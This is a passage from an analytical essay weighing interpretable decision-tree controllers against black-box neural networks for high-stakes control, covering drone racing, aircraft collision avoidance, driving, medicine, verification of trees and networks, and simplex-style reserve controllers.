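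A randomised trial could compare interpretable and black-box policies directly by assigning some patients to each. Without one, equal scores on past records don't establish that the policies would be equally good for patients. Zhang suggests a more modest use for interpretable policies. Researchers often estimate a policy to find ideas for further study rather than to treat patients, and for that purpose a policy they can understand may be more useful than a black box.

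### Do the domains' features predict the winner?

Three features might explain why the results differ: how many meaningful variables there are, how quickly the policy must act, and whether researchers trust their simulator.

| Domain | Variables | Time between decisions | Simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-room heating | 10, of which 2 matter | slow | proofs rely on an exact model | 4-leaf tree meets the specification |
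| ACAS Xu | 7 | 1 second | detailed, with sensor noise | networks match the table; trees copy it less well |
| Driving in nuPlan | many: roads and all nearby traffic | about 0.1 seconds | traffic behaves unrealistically | rules and learned planners close; combinations best |
| Drone racing | 36 | 0.01 seconds | good enough to train for real flight | network wins |
| Seizure treatment | medical history and drug response | typically hours | none that could replace a trial | unknown |

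The number of variables in a control problem is a poor guide to whether an interpretable model can match a black box. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has only seven variables, yet decision trees of up to 100 megabytes copied it less accurately than a small neural network did. Driving involves far more variables, and simple rules still do well.

Speed fits the pattern better, since the network's clearest win is in the fastest domain, but one fast domain is too few to show that speed is what matters. In their experiments, Song and colleagues traced that win to the goal and to errors in the equations, and the optimal controllers were fast enough to fly the drone.

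Researchers need a trusted simulator mainly to find out whether interpretable models or black boxes perform better. A simulator also helps black boxes directly, because a network can practise for the equivalent of many flights without harming anyone. The drone's network trained in minutes and then flew a real drone, but this approach would be impossible with patients.

The margin for error seems to explain more than any of the three. Many different actions keep a room warm enough, so a four-leaf tree can do it. Ordinary driving also leaves room for choice, and 15 candidate paths usually include a good one. A racing drone at full thrust has almost no margin, and there the network performs better. This explanation comes from looking back at a handful of cases, so it needs testing on new ones. A dtControl tree that could choose between nearly equal ACAS Xu advisories would be a good first test.

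## When does better performance justify a black box?

On some tasks, such as drone racing, a black box still performs better than any controller a person can read. Anyone who wants to use a black box where people could get hurt must decide whether the extra performance justifies being unable to read the controller.

### Rudin's two rules

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the commercial incentive to keep models secret. A company can charge for every prediction from a proprietary model, but it has little to sell if three published rules work as well. The company may also be unaffected by its model's mistakes, even if a typing error in a risk score makes a prisoner serve extra years.

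She first proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests treating the sale of such a black box as a form of false advertising. Developers would lose their licensing income, so a funder could pay them a lump sum and release the model to the public.

Rudin admits that applying this rule too broadly could discourage companies from work that would benefit society. In one of her examples, Google used a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerously bad. But Rudin accepts that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to make its models transparent.

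Her second, weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy justified the black box. Rudin expects organisations to make a serious attempt at an interpretable model, because a careless attempt would invite criticism.

In control, outsiders might not recognise a careless attempt to build an interpretable model. On the lander, Paleja and colleagues' large tree, trained by imitation without DAgger, did very badly, while their eight-leaf tree with full formulas matched the best network. A company could truthfully report only the first tree, and its customers would wrongly conclude that the task needs a black box. If it also reported the second tree, Rudin's first rule would prohibit the network.

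Neither rule settles whether to use a black box when the interpretable model performs worse. Suppose a network lands safely in 99.9% of episodes and the best interpretable policy does so in 99.7%. The first rule doesn't apply because their performance isn't equal. The second requires the company to publish the 99.7% figure, but doesn't specify how large a difference would justify using the network.

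### The case for reliability

A black box is easiest to defend when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, as in choosing which advertisement to show. That defence doesn't apply to high-stakes control, where the remaining argument is that the black box gives the best results available, so refusing to use it harms the people it would have protected.

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that better performance can justify using a black box in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with him but quote his warning that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because the evidence shows that they work.

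A treatment that people can explain may still be a bad one. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Similarly, each action of the four-leaf lander tree has a sensible reason, but the tree would fly the lander badly.

London objects to accepting a less accurate model only when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risk. His argument would no longer count against a simple model if researchers showed that doctors who can read it prevent more deaths than its lower accuracy causes, so part of the dispute is about facts that could be measured.

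In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) lists the philosopher Maya Krishnan among the pragmatists, who hold that a model's opacity is a problem when it gets in the way of some purpose. On this view, people should first decide what they want to achieve by interpreting a controller. A reliable neural network may serve them better than a readable decision tree if they want fewer crashes, but a low crash rate doesn't help them establish the cause of a particular crash.

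### Does a good record carry over?

Grote objects that evidence of a model's accuracy transfers to new settings less well than evidence from drug trials. A diagnostic model may fail in a hospital that uses different cameras or treats different kinds of patients. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders, none of which is a sign of disease.

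A controller trained in a simulator carries the same risk, because its failure rate was measured in the simulator and may be different in the real world. Grote notes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. It can still help an inspector notice that a policy depends on something that will change. Grote also doubts that very simple models are feasible in medicine, and prefers networks with some interpretable parts.

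Another objection, from Hatherley and colleagues, is that a more accurate model may not lead to better health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice if the algorithm seems opaque, even when following the advice would produce better results. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore save more patients. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that accuracy shouldn't always come first, but not that medicine should reject black boxes.

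This second objection is strongest when a person can review the model's decisions before they take effect, as when a doctor can overrule a treatment policy. It matters much less for a lander that acts fifty times a second, since nobody could review those actions in time. But people still decide whether to let the lander fly, and at that stage they can inspect and correct a readable policy.

### One failure against three

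Suppose a network fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and a readable policy in 3. Before deployment, inspectors read the policy and correct some of its faults, which removes a share r of its failures. They can't read the network, so its failure rate stays the same. The readable policy is then safer if

3 × (1 − r) < 1, which means r > 2/3.

Over 100,000 flights, the network would crash about 100 times and the uninspected policy 300 times, so the inspectors would have to prevent more than 200 crashes. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two failure rates. Inspection would have to remove more than 90% of the readable policy's failures if that policy failed ten times as often as the network, but only more than a third if it failed one and a half times as often.

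No one appears to have measured r for a control policy, since the user studies didn't ask people to find faults. Without that measurement, neither side can say which policy would be safer after inspection.

The example understates how well the network could perform, because engineers can repair a network without reading it. Julian and colleagues cut near-collisions with their aircraft networks by 22%, though they used a table of correct scores that most engineers wouldn't have. If engineers cut the network's failures by the same percentage here, inspecting the readable policy would have to remove more than 74% of its failures.

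The failure rates may also be wrong. If they come from 1,000 test episodes each, the network failed once and the readable policy three times. If the two policies were equally safe and had four failures between them, the network would have at most one of the four about 31% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the network is safer. Testers would need roughly 8,000 episodes for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1 and 3 failures in 1,000. Running that many episodes is easy in a simulator but expensive with real aircraft.

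Running more simulated episodes doesn't help if the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause failures. Suppose ice blocks a sensor in one real flight in 500, the simulator doesn't model ice, and the network crashes whenever the sensor is blocked. The network's real failure rate is then about 3 in 1,000. A readable policy that handles ice would be just as safe before any inspection. If the readable policy also crashes, its failure rate rises to about 5 in 1,000, and inspection has to remove more than 40% of its failures to beat the network, instead of 67%. The lower threshold helps only if inspectors can find the ice problem by reading the policy.

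Repairs can also cause new failures. If an engineer adds the missing spin test to the lander tree, the craft will reach different states, and leaves that used to work well may produce bad actions there. Suppose inspectors introduce one new failure for every five they remove. The readable policy would then outperform the network only if they removed more than 83% of the original failures. If they introduced one for every three, removing all the original failures would only bring the readable policy level with the network.

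Trees may be easier to repair than networks, because changing the action in one leaf affects the policy's choices only in that leaf's region, while retraining a network can change its actions anywhere. But a changed action can still affect the rest of a flight, so engineers would need to retest a repaired tree.

Inspectors can also prevent failures without repairing the policy. If they see that it can't handle a strong crosswind, the operator can ground the craft in such weather. This means fewer flights but introduces no new faults. An operator could do the same with a network if tests had exposed the weakness.

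### What a computer can check

Approval can rely on a computer as well as on people reading the policy, because a computer can calculate every output that a tree could produce over a range of inputs. Paleja and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to be sure that a car never accelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared when a person is within 5 metres.

For an axis-aligned tree, the computer starts with a box containing every possible state. Each test cuts a box in two, so every leaf ends up with its own box. If a leaf has a fixed action, the computer only has to compare that action with the permitted range.

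Bounding the output of a leaf with a linear formula takes slightly more work. In one leaf of the lander tree that Paleja and colleagues printed, the main engine's setting is 2.1 × tilt + 0.2. If the tilt is between −0.1 and 0.3, the output is between −0.01 and 0.83. With several variables, the computer finds the largest output by taking the upper limit of each variable with a positive weight and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one.

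Paleja and colleagues show that the whole check takes O(nd) time for a tree with n nodes and d variables, whether its leaves contain fixed actions or linear formulas. Doubling n or d roughly doubles the time. Oblique tests make the check slower because they create regions with slanted sides, so the computer can no longer treat each variable separately. It can still check each region with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a linear formula under linear limits.

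The same boxes show how large a sensor error would have to be to change the action. In the state traced earlier for the four-leaf tree, the tilt is 0.04, the vertical velocity is −0.45 and the main engine is firing. An error of just over 0.06 in the tilt would turn the engine off, whereas the velocity reading would have to be wrong by 0.15. (The formula that Paleja and colleagues print for this distance looks mistaken. It uses the variable that needs to change least, which often gives zero, when it should use the one that needs to change most.)

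The speed of this check is a reason to prefer trees to networks, but not small trees to large ones. A tree with 1,024 leaves and 17 variables is far too big to read, yet n × d is only about 35,000, which is very little work for a computer. A regulator who cares only about such checks could therefore accept a much larger tree than a person could follow.

Networks are harder to check. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Once we know which units are passing on their inputs, the rest of the calculation is linear. But 32 units can be on or off in about 4 billion combinations, and each further unit doubles that number. Paleja and colleagues cite a proof that checking such a network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

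That result concerns the worst case, but verification software can often rule out many combinations at once. Kohler and colleagues used it on small ReLU networks, running 500 random queries per task to check whether any state in one range could lead to an action in another. The time needed rose steeply with the size of the network. Other methods use approximations that are faster but sometimes fail to confirm that a safe network is safe.

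Someone also has to decide what to check, and a tree that passes many checks may still fail in a way nobody thought to ask about. Kohler and colleagues describe designing questions that cover every risk as an open problem, which is why they used random ones.

### Safe outputs do not guarantee a safe flight

Even a complete check of a policy's outputs doesn't prove that the system it controls is safe. A computer could prove that the four-leaf lander tree always fires the correct side booster when the tilt exceeds 0.10 in either direction, but the craft could still rock from side to side indefinitely.

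Suppose the craft starts with a tilt of 0.20 and no spin, and nothing slows its rotation except the boosters. One booster turns it back until the tilt reaches 0.10, then switches off. The craft keeps rotating past upright to −0.10, where the other booster starts to slow it. By symmetry, it stops at −0.20 and then swings back the same way, even though every output is the one the check requires.

A proof about the flight has to cover the *closed loop*, meaning the policy together with the system it controls. One method is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the earlier cart example, the positions within 0.1 of the target form such a set, because the student's errors are too small to push the cart out.

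Proving this requires the cart's equation of motion as well as the policy, so the proof holds only if the equation is accurate. The drone that crashed when it tried to track a precomputed flight shows what can happen when such equations are inaccurate. A simple policy makes such proofs easier, but the physics of a walking robot may be much more complicated than the tree that controls it.

### A simple controller in reserve

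Engineers can also combine the two kinds of controller. In the *simplex architecture*, a complex controller such as a neural network normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. A monitor must trigger the switch before the network's next command could put the system in a state from which the simple controller can't recover.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 10 metres to stop. The network chooses a new action every tenth of a second and can accelerate the car by at most 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car travels about 1.0 metre during the next step and reaches 10.3 metres per second. It then needs 10.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller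 if the gap is less than about 11.6 metres.

The calculation doesn't depend on anything inside the network, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof, as long as the limit on acceleration stays the same. The two driving planners that make emergency stops, PDM-Closed and Mosaic, work similarly, but they don't offer the same guarantee because they check for collisions only two seconds ahead and rely on predictions of what other drivers will do.

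A small decision tree could work well as the reserve controller, since it would only have to keep the system safe, not match the network's speed or efficiency. The permissive controllers that Ashok and colleagues turned into trees could also serve as monitors, letting the network act whenever its chosen action is one they permit.

This arrangement gives up some of the network's performance. If the simple controller could brake only half as hard, the monitor would have to step in at about 22 metres, and in dense traffic the network might rarely drive. A racing drone would lose even more performance, because it wins by flying close to the limit of what it can recover from.

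Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and stopping a patient's medication can be as dangerous as continuing it. Even for the car, the safety guarantee depends on the assumed braking force, which would be too high on an icy road.

The network also remains a black box while it is in control. After an incident, investigators could find out when the monitor switched controllers, but not why the network had steered towards danger. The monitor prevents only the dangers that its designers specified. A treatment policy, for example, could stay below the maximum safe dose and still choose a drug that doesn't help.

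A reserve controller would change the earlier comparison of failure rates. If only the network had one, and it prevented 90% of the network's failures, the network would fail in 1 of 10,000 episodes. Inspection would then have to remove almost 97% of the readable policy's failures to make that policy safer. But the readable policy could have the same reserve controller. If that prevented 90% of its failures too, inspection would again have to remove two thirds of the remaining failures, and the difference between the two policies without inspection would shrink from 2 failures in 1,000 episodes to 2 in 10,000. People who value readability for other reasons, such as investigating accidents, would then give up much less safety by choosing the readable policy.
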